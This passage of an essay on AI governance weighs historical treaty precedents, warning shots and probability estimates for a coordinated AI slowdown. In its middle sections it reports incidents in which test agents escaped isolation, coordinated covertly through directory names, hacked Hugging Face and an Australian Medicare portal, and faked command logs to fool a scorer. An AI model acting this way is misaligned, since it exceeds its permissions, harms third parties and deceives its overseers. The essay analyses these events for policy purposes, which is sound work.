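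International limits took longer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and monitoring but contained no controls. That same year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring governments to agree to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phaseout. DeSombre points out that the negotiations began when governments were unsure both how bad the damage was and how much preventing it would cost.

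The protocol also dealt with a serious coordination problem. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so a country that gave them up would pay the whole cost of switching but share the benefit with every other country. Suppose, for illustration, that switching costs a country $100 million and its own switch gives it only $20 million worth of protection. Whatever other countries did, it would do better to refuse, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

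Trade restrictions changed the calculation. Members agreed to limit trade in CFCs and related goods with countries outside the protocol, an approach that the OECD describes as novel. If a country that stayed out lost $1 million in trade for each of the *n* members, joining would pay when

$$20 + n > 100 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > 80$$

The trade measures had turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which a country should join if it expected more than 80 others to join, and otherwise stay out. Few developing countries signed at first, but a fund later helped them buy the new chemicals, and Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* puts the eventual membership at 197 parties.

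It is harder to say how much political will the protocol required. Chemical companies, and the people who bought refrigerators and air conditioners, stood to pay for the change. But *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the agreement. CFCs were becoming less profitable, promising alternatives already existed, and international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market for the replacements. DuPont also faced the threat of regulation at home.

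People still dispute whether the substitutes made regulation possible or the threat of regulation produced the substitutes. If regulation came first, governments accepted a cost before they knew how large it would be, which is much better evidence of political will than accepting the fairly small sacrifice required if the substitutes already existed.

All three parts were present when countries agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but cheap substitutes for CFCs probably helped with each of them. A company with a replacement to sell has less reason to deny the science, and a country that gives up little has less to fear if a rival cheats. The protocol's success is therefore weak evidence that the parts are separate. The American ban on CFC spray cans is better evidence, because it shows that one government was willing to act nine years before the major producing countries agreed on any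 limits.

### Atomic energy in 1946

The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 about an arms race, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the bomb could do. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how, by 1946, many officials and members of the public expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it had about half a dozen.

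American officials asked a group of experts to design a system of control. The group included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police governments that ran their own dangerous plants. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and operate the plants itself. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any dangerous plant run by a national government would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

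The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on June 14. In Baruch (1946), *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded swift punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to protect itself with a Security Council veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

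Both sides had something serious to lose. The United States was bringing its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet divisions in Europe. The Soviet Union relied on secrecy, which made its factories harder for American bombers to find and attack. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium reserves and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

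The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, its abstention effectively defeated it.

On one reading this was a coordination failure. Each government said it would give up atomic weapons if the other could be trusted, but they could not agree on who should take the first risk. Any workable treaty needed enough inspection to reassure the United States but not so much that it endangered the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have met both conditions.

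There is also strong evidence that political will was missing. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's conclusion, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given it up. In October 1946, another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them diplomatic leverage, and Baruch's team supported international control only on terms that required no substantial American compromise.

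Leaders understood what a bomb could do to a city, but many underestimated the arms race. American officials expected to keep their nuclear monopoly for many years, partly because they thought Soviet industry was too backward and short of good uranium. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Stalin does not seem to have been very afraid of either the bomb or an arms race.

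A later Soviet offer makes the case harder to classify. In June 1947 Gromyko proposed an international commission whose inspectors would periodically visit mines and atomic plants in every country. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientific adviser to the French delegation, wrote home that the odds of an agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviets still insisted that the ban on weapons take effect first, and the Western majority rejected the plan in April 1948.

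In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt later wondered whether he had helped to destroy a unique chance. He did not think either country would have renounced the bomb by then, but he thought serious talks might have led to a treaty that left only two nuclear powers, each with a small arsenal, before anyone built a hydrogen bomb. He also acknowledged that Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse it.

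Stalin would probably have refused even a verified agreement that bound everyone. His refusal suggests that political will was missing in Moscow, but much more weakly than it would if inspection had been safe. An inspector's list of Soviet atomic plants would also have been a list of targets, so even a leader who sincerely wanted a world without atomic weapons might have refused inspection.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better policymaking would have rescued the talks. The changes they think might have done so include Stalin's death in 1945 (a change in will), equal military strength on both sides (coordination), and leaders who were far more worried about an arms race (recognition). They caution that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so the relative importance of the causes remains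 uncertain. The episode does show that a weapon can be widely feared without any agreement to control it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons program, before any treaty required other countries to do the same. This took only modest political will, because the United States kept its nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological ones would be much use militarily.

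Nixon also backed a British proposal for an international ban. The Soviet Union agreed to support it in 1971, but only if the provisions for verification were removed. The United States and Britain accepted this because they thought a treaty needed Soviet participation. According to Cross (2021), American officials had thought it unlikely that Moscow would accept inspections on its territory, and the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement". Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A country that suspected cheating could ask the Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

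The Soviets were expanding their own program as they signed. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation ever undertook. A network called Biopreparat employed around 60,000 people, according to the Atlantic Council, and the program could produce tons of anthrax, smallpox and other agents a year. Some of the work took place at sites officially developing vaccines.

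In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military facility. Western governments could not determine the cause without access to the site. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts that the leak was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

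Even some Soviet officials who defended the country's record knew that their defense was false. In 1990 the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, took a draft denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov. CISSM (2019) reproduces their exchange, in which Karpov said he knew that none of it was true.

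The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest example of a treaty without coordination. Governments had recognized the danger of biological weapons and nearly all the formal steps had gone well, but the Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful members, never slowed its weapons program. The number of signatures in 1975 was therefore a poor measure of civilization's adequacy.

The Soviet Union's reasons for cheating are less certain. It rejected inspections and expanded its program while the United States was closing its own, which looks like a lack of will. But Alibek later said that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States was secretly continuing too. If Soviet leaders sincerely believed the same, inspections might have changed their minds, and the failure was partly one of coordination. The belief also suited people whose careers depended on the program.

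UnHerd (2022) reports that the United States mostly blocked later attempts to add verification inspections because of private companies' concerns, which dated from a round of mutual inspections with Russia in the 1990s. A government may be willing to give up a weapon and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its pharmaceutical plants. Proposals for verifying limits on AI could meet the same resistance from labs that want to protect their methods.

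### How AI differs

Time is the most obvious difference. Thirteen years passed between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol. Leading AI researchers and the heads of several labs signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, and thirteen years from then is 2036, years after Kokotajlo expects AI to take over AI research. The atomic negotiators, who failed, had just over three years between Baruch's speech and the first Soviet test, which is closer to the time AI policymakers may have.

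AI is also worth much more to the people who would have to restrain it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that atomic energy had no clear economic value in the 1940s and governments controlled its development, whereas private companies build AI and already sell it around the world. Refrigerators work about as well with a different coolant, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute for a company or government that wants it. More limited AI systems could provide some of the benefits and make restraint easier to accept, as the spray-can replacements did, but they would not offer the same advantage over a rival.

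The military incentives for nuclear weapons and AI also differ. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, building more adds relatively little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding military value, so rivals may never both feel they have enough.

Critics of comparing AI with nuclear weapons often point to the number of actors involved in AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, lists the prominent role of companies and other non-state actors among the common objections. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI as involving more diverse actors and sharper competition than climate policy. The number of actors may matter less at the frontier for now, because the leading labs depend on a few chip manufacturers, much as the world once depended on a few producers of CFCs. A large data center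 is also harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant. Both advantages will shrink as computing requirements fall.

Finally, people disagree much more about whether losing control of AI is a real danger. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb does, and the ozone warning rested on a chemical reaction that scientists could test. The AI risk depends on arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Governments agreed to act on ozone before the science was settled, but they had inexpensive substitutes to turn to. AI may require them to accept a much larger sacrifice on more disputed evidence.

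An AI agreement could be easier to keep than the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union could expect to gain from a secret stockpile of anthrax as long as nobody found it, but a government that recognized the danger of superintelligence would have much less reason to build it in secret.

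## Whether warning shots turn recognition into action

Hiroshima convinced governments that atomic weapons were dangerous, and many people expect an accident to do the same for AI. They are counting on a warning shot, which is a harmful or alarming event that reveals a larger danger but falls short of catastrophe. If they are right, the politics of 2026 are a poor guide to later policy, because a government that refuses to slow down today might agree after a serious enough warning shot.

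### Soares's argument from COVID-19

Nate Soares argued in 2022 that a warning shot probably wouldn't help much. In early 2021 he had told people who worried about both pandemics and AI that pandemic policy was a practice run for AI policy. By the following year he thought the practice had gone badly. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. COVID-19 was a warning shot for engineered pandemics. It killed tens of millions of people and did trillions of dollars of damage.
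2. One obvious response was to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, in order to study them.
3. A ban should have been far easier than restraining AI. Public money pays for much of the research and few people have a stake in it, whereas huge commercial interests support AI and the case for catastrophe is more abstract.
4. Governments did not ban the research and went on funding it. If they failed at the easier task after a real disaster, they would probably fail at the harder one too.

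The first step is weaker than it looks. Nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory, and an official who thinks it came from an animal could see the pandemic as a reason to study dangerous viruses more. The fourth step is also slightly out of date, because in May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy. But the suspension came five years after the pandemic began and did not cover privately funded work.

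Readers raised several objections to the argument. The only viable one Daniel Kokotajlo had heard was that a government can be good at one thing and bad at another, even when the first is harder. On that view, COVID-19 is a single example, and there might still be about a 10% chance that governments behave sanely on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government capable of handling AI would still have failed on virus research 60% of the time, and an incapable one 95% of the time. Someone who started at even odds would have little reason to give up, because the chance that their government is capable would fall only from 50% to 39%.

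Other readers pointed to cases where governments had acted strongly, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer repairs, and the American program that helped dismantle Soviet weapons. One reader countered with a finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Many people do want advanced AI. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because many countries had reason to want them and few built them, but both superpowers opposed their spread and could pressure their allies.

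The pandemic campaigners may not have tried for long enough. A reader with experience of policy work said that activists normally expect to spend six to ten years on a significant reform. One eight-year, $100 million campaign helped win the American law that lets the government negotiate some drug prices. This suggests that governments can respond to sustained campaigns, but many people in the AI debate don't expect to have that long.

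Another objection was that warning shots could help without any new law, by persuading researchers to work on alignment or companies to adopt safety techniques and slow their releases. Soares accepted that someone could reasonably claim that governments were never needed. But he argued that anyone who does rely on governments has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

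### Preparedness and trust in 177 countries

Soares was writing about whether governments prevent the next disaster, not how well they cope with one already under way. Countries differed widely in how well they coped with COVID-19. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a study in The Lancet, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) estimated infection and death rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted for differences such as age and wealth, then looked for national characteristics associated with better results.

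Scores for pandemic preparedness, which rate things like laboratories and emergency plans, had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Higher trust was associated with lower infection rates. The model implies that there would have been 12.9% fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40.3% fewer if every country had at least as much trust between people. These estimates are valid only if trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish, and most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

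The result is still a reason not to judge a government's readiness for AI by its institutes and response plans. It also suggests that a government might recognize a danger and issue the right orders, but people might not believe it.

### What a warning shot has to do

An event can be alarming and still fail to change policy, because it has to meet several conditions at once.

| Condition | What it requires |
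|---|---|
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger danger. |
| Visceral | People feel its effects or can easily picture them. |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough that people don't get used to it. |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds have to change. |
| Attributable | People can see that AI played a major part. |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development. |
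| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready. |

An attack's technical seriousness matters less than the disruption it causes. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They damaged no equipment, but the company shut the pipeline, and drivers in the southeastern United States queued for gasoline.

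Backlash against AI may be the hardest condition to meet, because a frightening event can instead speed up AI development. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments would want more AI to develop vaccines. After a cyberattack, companies can argue that defenders need the same models the attackers used.

By the summer of 2026, several incidents that could have served as warning shots had already failed to do so. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists a Chinese state hacking campaign in which Anthropic's Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and an attack on nine Mexican government agencies in which the hacker used both Claude and ChatGPT. In April, Anthropic had also disclosed that a model broke out of its test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the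 July incident drew attention partly because the company responsible announced that it mattered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was an unreleased research model. Each copy of a model worked on a task by itself, as an agent, and was supposed to be isolated in a virtual computer with no internet access. The agents could install software only through an internal server.

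OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May 12, during training, when an agent left a note on that server asking whether others had found a missing file. Agents began using the server as a message board, and two weeks later one found a way to make the server fetch pages from the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a server outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed.

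By July 8 the agents had made a new board by writing messages into the names of directories. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems discussed on the board.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated there, sending some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 joined the attack that followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every problem. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they kept going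 because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer.

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on the company's servers, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked the method.

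Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the behavior on the board was clearly unethical and left. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorization and continued.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had assumed a few agents escaped separately to steal an answer key. Instead, she found large teams dividing up research, and agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

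Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. An alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19, the company connected its agents to the attack on July 20, and it told the public on July 21. OpenAI later found that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

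### The Medicare portal

OpenAI then searched its records for similar behavior and found an earlier case. On June 19, an agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

The agent read internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. The breach was tiny by Australian standards. In 2022, hackers took data on about 9.7 million people from the insurer Medibank, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". He was troubled that nobody had asked the agent to break in.

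Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to show how slowly the warning reached the Australian government. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12 but did not email the government until September 10. It sent the email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff first read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

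OpenAI told no one in Australia about the break-in for 83 days, and the prime minister's office didn't find out until roughly 92 days after it happened. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap after August to "validating and investigating the facts". But Australia's own security agencies had also missed the intrusion all that time.

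### Who responded

OpenAI changed the most. Besides pausing training, it restricted access to the research model and was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run in late August. It also began requiring automatic monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the changes brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

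It also let outsiders investigate, but on terms it set. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that three researchers had a few days in the company's offices and could study only one week of a two-month episode. The incident also prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which is how it found the unauthorized access described earlier.

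The first reaction in Washington came on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, when Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have applied to the event that inspired it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

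The FRONTIER Act, also introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsors had been working on a draft since June, so at least one response was nearly ready when the warning came, but the bill has not passed either.

The people with the most power to advance such bills were not persuaded. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington a week after the disclosure, pressing for a speedy rollout of OpenAI's latest model. In September, after the heads of the labs had called for a slower pace, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*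 (2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, almost four months after the disclosure, and no court has ruled yet. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every occasion as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe about $400,000 between them. The state also wants court-ordered changes to the company's practices and the surrender of any profits from them, which could hurt the company more. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, according to the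 Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Australia closed the portal, moved its data to a safer system and set up a taskforce. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) adds that an inquiry would consider criminal charges against OpenAI. The government was already interested in a dedicated AI safety law, and the breach strengthened its case for introducing one in 2027.

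The public's reaction is harder to judge. Some people doubted the story's framing from the start. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said OpenAI's announcement was public relations first and an apology second. The share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast barely differed between the February and September polls, so the attack does not seem to have changed many minds about speed.

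Warning shots may have made people care more about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

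### How Soares's prediction has held up

Congress did roughly what Soares would have expected. More than four months after a company announced that its own AI had attacked another firm, no federal law required labs to report such incidents, let alone slow down. His critics were right that governments differ in how they respond, since California and Australia did more than the federal government. The critics who looked to companies were closest to right, but this hardly counts against Soares, who, as one of his defenders explained, put more hope in corporations than in governments.

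Four months is a short time for legislation, and the new Congress does not sit until January. But even the strongest reactions have fallen well short of what Soares would call adequate. They aim for better-contained tests, faster reporting and more honest claims about safety. Bonta contrasted "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" with what he saw as the real cause, a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, the remedy is to make OpenAI more careful, and nobody has to slow AI down. OpenAI's finding that existing monitors would have caught the attack also suggests that more care would be enough.

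The attack met some of the conditions for a warning shot. It was sudden, OpenAI's admission left little doubt that AI was responsible, and it surprised even an investigator who studies these risks for a living. But it was not very visceral. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts, and the attack caused no public disruption such as lines for gasoline. Any backlash fell mostly on one company.

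Neither COVID-19 nor the Hugging Face attack shows how leaders would react if AI agents killed thousands of people, because COVID-19 was a warning about viruses and the attack did little damage. The attack also didn't test political will, since nobody offered Trump or Altman a verified joint slowdown. If Trump sincerely believes the danger is a hoax, his refusal to act is a failure of recognition. Kokotajlo slightly raised his odds for Plan A, which seems about right given this evidence.

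A bigger warning might settle more, but it may not be visible to anyone. Cotra judged that the attack was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In August she thought agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within another six months. The agents in July concentrated on fooling a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that tried to hide could leave investigators much less evidence, so she is not sure the world will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

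## How the three parts combine into one estimate

Whether or not a warning shot comes, a forecaster may want a single figure for the chance that governments and labs would slow AI down if safety required it. Suppose she gives recognition of the danger a 60% chance, political will 50% and coordination 40%. The obvious calculation is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

That 12% is correct only if the three parts are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change her estimates of the others. They are almost certainly not independent, and the right figure could easily be twice as high.

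### Why simple multiplication misleads

The rule that always works uses conditional probabilities, so that each step assumes the earlier ones went well. With *R* for recognition, *W* for will and *C* for coordination,

$$P(R, W, C) = P(R)\times P(W\mid R)\times P(C\mid R, W)$$

Leaders who believe AI could kill them have a better reason to accept lost revenue than leaders who don't. The forecaster might therefore put will at 70% in the cases where leaders recognize the danger. Rivals who all see the danger and are all willing to pay face fewer obstacles to a deal, so she might put coordination at 60% in those cases. She then gets

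$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.252$$

She hasn't become more optimistic about any of the three overall. Will still comes to 50% if leaders who miss the danger would slow AI for some other reason, such as jobs, 20% of the time. Coordination still comes to 40% if rivals reach a deal in about 26% of the cases where recognition or will is missing. (These overall rates have to include slowing down for any reason, because the stricter definitions of will and coordination already assume that leaders know about the danger.)

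The forecaster's overall rates of 60%, 50% and 40% imply only that all three parts succeed together between 0% and 40% of the time. The maximum is 40% because coordination succeeds only that often, and the minimum is 0% because one part might always fail when the other two succeed. If she publishes only these three rates, she leaves out most of what determines the combined estimate.

If the estimate for each step is slightly too low, splitting the problem into more steps makes the combined estimate even less accurate, because the errors multiply. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this mistake, known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a slowdown requires eight steps, and each has a 90% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The overall chance is 43%, but someone who cautiously estimated 80% for every step would get 17%.

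Conditional probabilities are also hard to estimate. To judge how likely political will is given recognition, the forecaster has to picture a world where presidents and lab leaders have come to believe that AI could kill everyone, and ask what else must have changed for that to happen. If she pictures today's politicians with only that belief changed, her estimate will probably be too low.

One possible change is a serious accident. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that an accident could convince people of the danger and help rivals agree by giving them an obvious thing to ban, the capability that caused it. The invented figures below assume that the chance of such an accident is 50% and that the three parts are independent once we know whether it has happened.

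| | Serious accident | No serious accident | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Will | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Coordination | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 34% | 2% | 18% |

The overall rates are the ones she started with, but the chance of getting all three is 18% instead of 12%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the world with the accident.

### How the parts affect one another

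Political will can improve recognition. A government that is ready to act has a use for good evidence, so it is more likely to pay for testing and inspectors. A lab leader who has already decided to carry on has little reason to order a study that might show she should stop.

Competition can also damage recognition. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. An agreement between rivals that reduced this pressure might help regulators learn more.

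The effect of coordination on will is probably the most important. Carlsmith points out that people who foresee that a slowdown will fail are less likely to set one up. Suppose a president would have to spend 3 units of political support to seek a treaty, and a treaty that lasted would be worth 10 to her. If *q* is her estimate of the chance that it would last, she should try when

$$10q > 3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 0.3$$

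She would try at 40% but not at 20%. If she doesn't try, other leaders have less reason to, so her pessimism is partly self-fulfilling.

This president would accept a verified joint slowdown if offered one, so she passes the test for political will. An observer might see leaders like her doing nothing and give will a low score. If he also gave coordination a low score because treaties fail, he would be counting the same problem twice.

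AI developers give much the same reasoning as the president. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

Expecting cooperation should have the opposite effect. In September, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and Berkowitz described their new position as putting safety ahead of growth even if that required sacrifices. The speed suggests that some leaders had been waiting for others to speak first, though it may only show that they risked little by speaking.

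Dependence between the parts can also lower the total. Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful, and a government that learns both may decide to race harder. For example, a more impressive model could strengthen Donald Trump's fear of losing ground to China. If recognizing the danger made coordination less likely in this way, the forecaster's 25% would be too high.

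### When one part can stand in for another

Multiplying the three parts also assumes that a slowdown requires all of them, which isn't always true. A lab with a lead can use a few months of it for safety without anyone else's agreement. A government that regulates its own companies doesn't need them to trust one another. Governments that join a slowdown because they fear terrorism or a rival's military supremacy, as Carlsmith describes, don't need to recognize that AI might escape human control.

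Other gaps are harder to fill. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent two labs from agreeing to pause. Even if both recognized the danger, they might be unable to pause together legally, however eager they were.

*Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, uses a point system to show how strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Its pillars are technical alignment research, safety-conscious deployment decisions, and coordination between those who might deploy advanced AI. Humanity needs about 100 points in total, which could be 33, 33 and 34 from the three pillars, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. Each pillar still needs some minimum, because even a cheap and simple alignment method is useless if the leading developers don't adopt it.

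Adding and multiplying give very different results for the same scores. A 90–5–5 split is a success under the points system, but if the scores were treated as probabilities and multiplied, the chance of success would be about 0.2%. Addition is the better model if a brilliant technical solution would leave careless leaders and hostile rivals with little to get wrong, while multiplication is better if each part has a job that the others can't do.

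The main weakness, according to the post, is that the pillars depend heavily on one another. If researchers learned to read an AI system's intentions reliably, that might be worth 60 points for alignment. It would also make deployment decisions much easier, because anyone could see whether a system was safe, and that might be worth another 60 points for almost no extra work. The post also leaves open whether "50% success" on a pillar means anything, or whether 100 is the right total.

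Another problem with using the deployment pillar to judge civilizational adequacy is that it combines recognition and will. The pillar fails if even one developer would release an unsafe system, whether because it doesn't recognize the danger or doesn't care. This rightly reflects that one careless developer may be enough for a catastrophe, but someone trying to raise the score would not know whether to send the developer better evidence or take the decision away from it.

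### Carlsmith's security factors

Carlsmith divides the problem differently. Each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the AI it can build and deploy safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range are, and capability restraint stops the frontier from moving too far.

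He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that can melt the slime harmlessly. Risk evaluation is a flashlight for finding the slime, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to wait until the lamp has melted it.

Civilization needs less restraint when its technical work is better, just as the explorers can wait less with a better lamp. A forecaster who considers only recognition, will and coordination might miss this and score a civilization as inadequate for refusing a delay that its technical work had made unnecessary.

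But Carlsmith's capability restraint covers things as different as one company's caution, voluntary agreements, government enforcement, limits on computing power and public protest. A lab leader who would stop if her rival did and one who would refuse any deal both count as lacking restraint, although inspectors would help only with the first. Carlsmith separates these obstacles when he discusses restraint in detail.

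Risk evaluation is also narrower than recognition in one respect. His examples include tests, forecasts and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). A lab could be excellent at all of these and still fail at recognition if its leader read only a two-line summary.

An average across developers doesn't capture civilization's position, either. Suppose one lab can safely handle AI up to level 10 on some scale, another can handle up to level 6, and both have built level 8. The average safe limit is 8, so the labs appear to be within it on average. But the second lab's AI is two levels above what that lab can safely handle.

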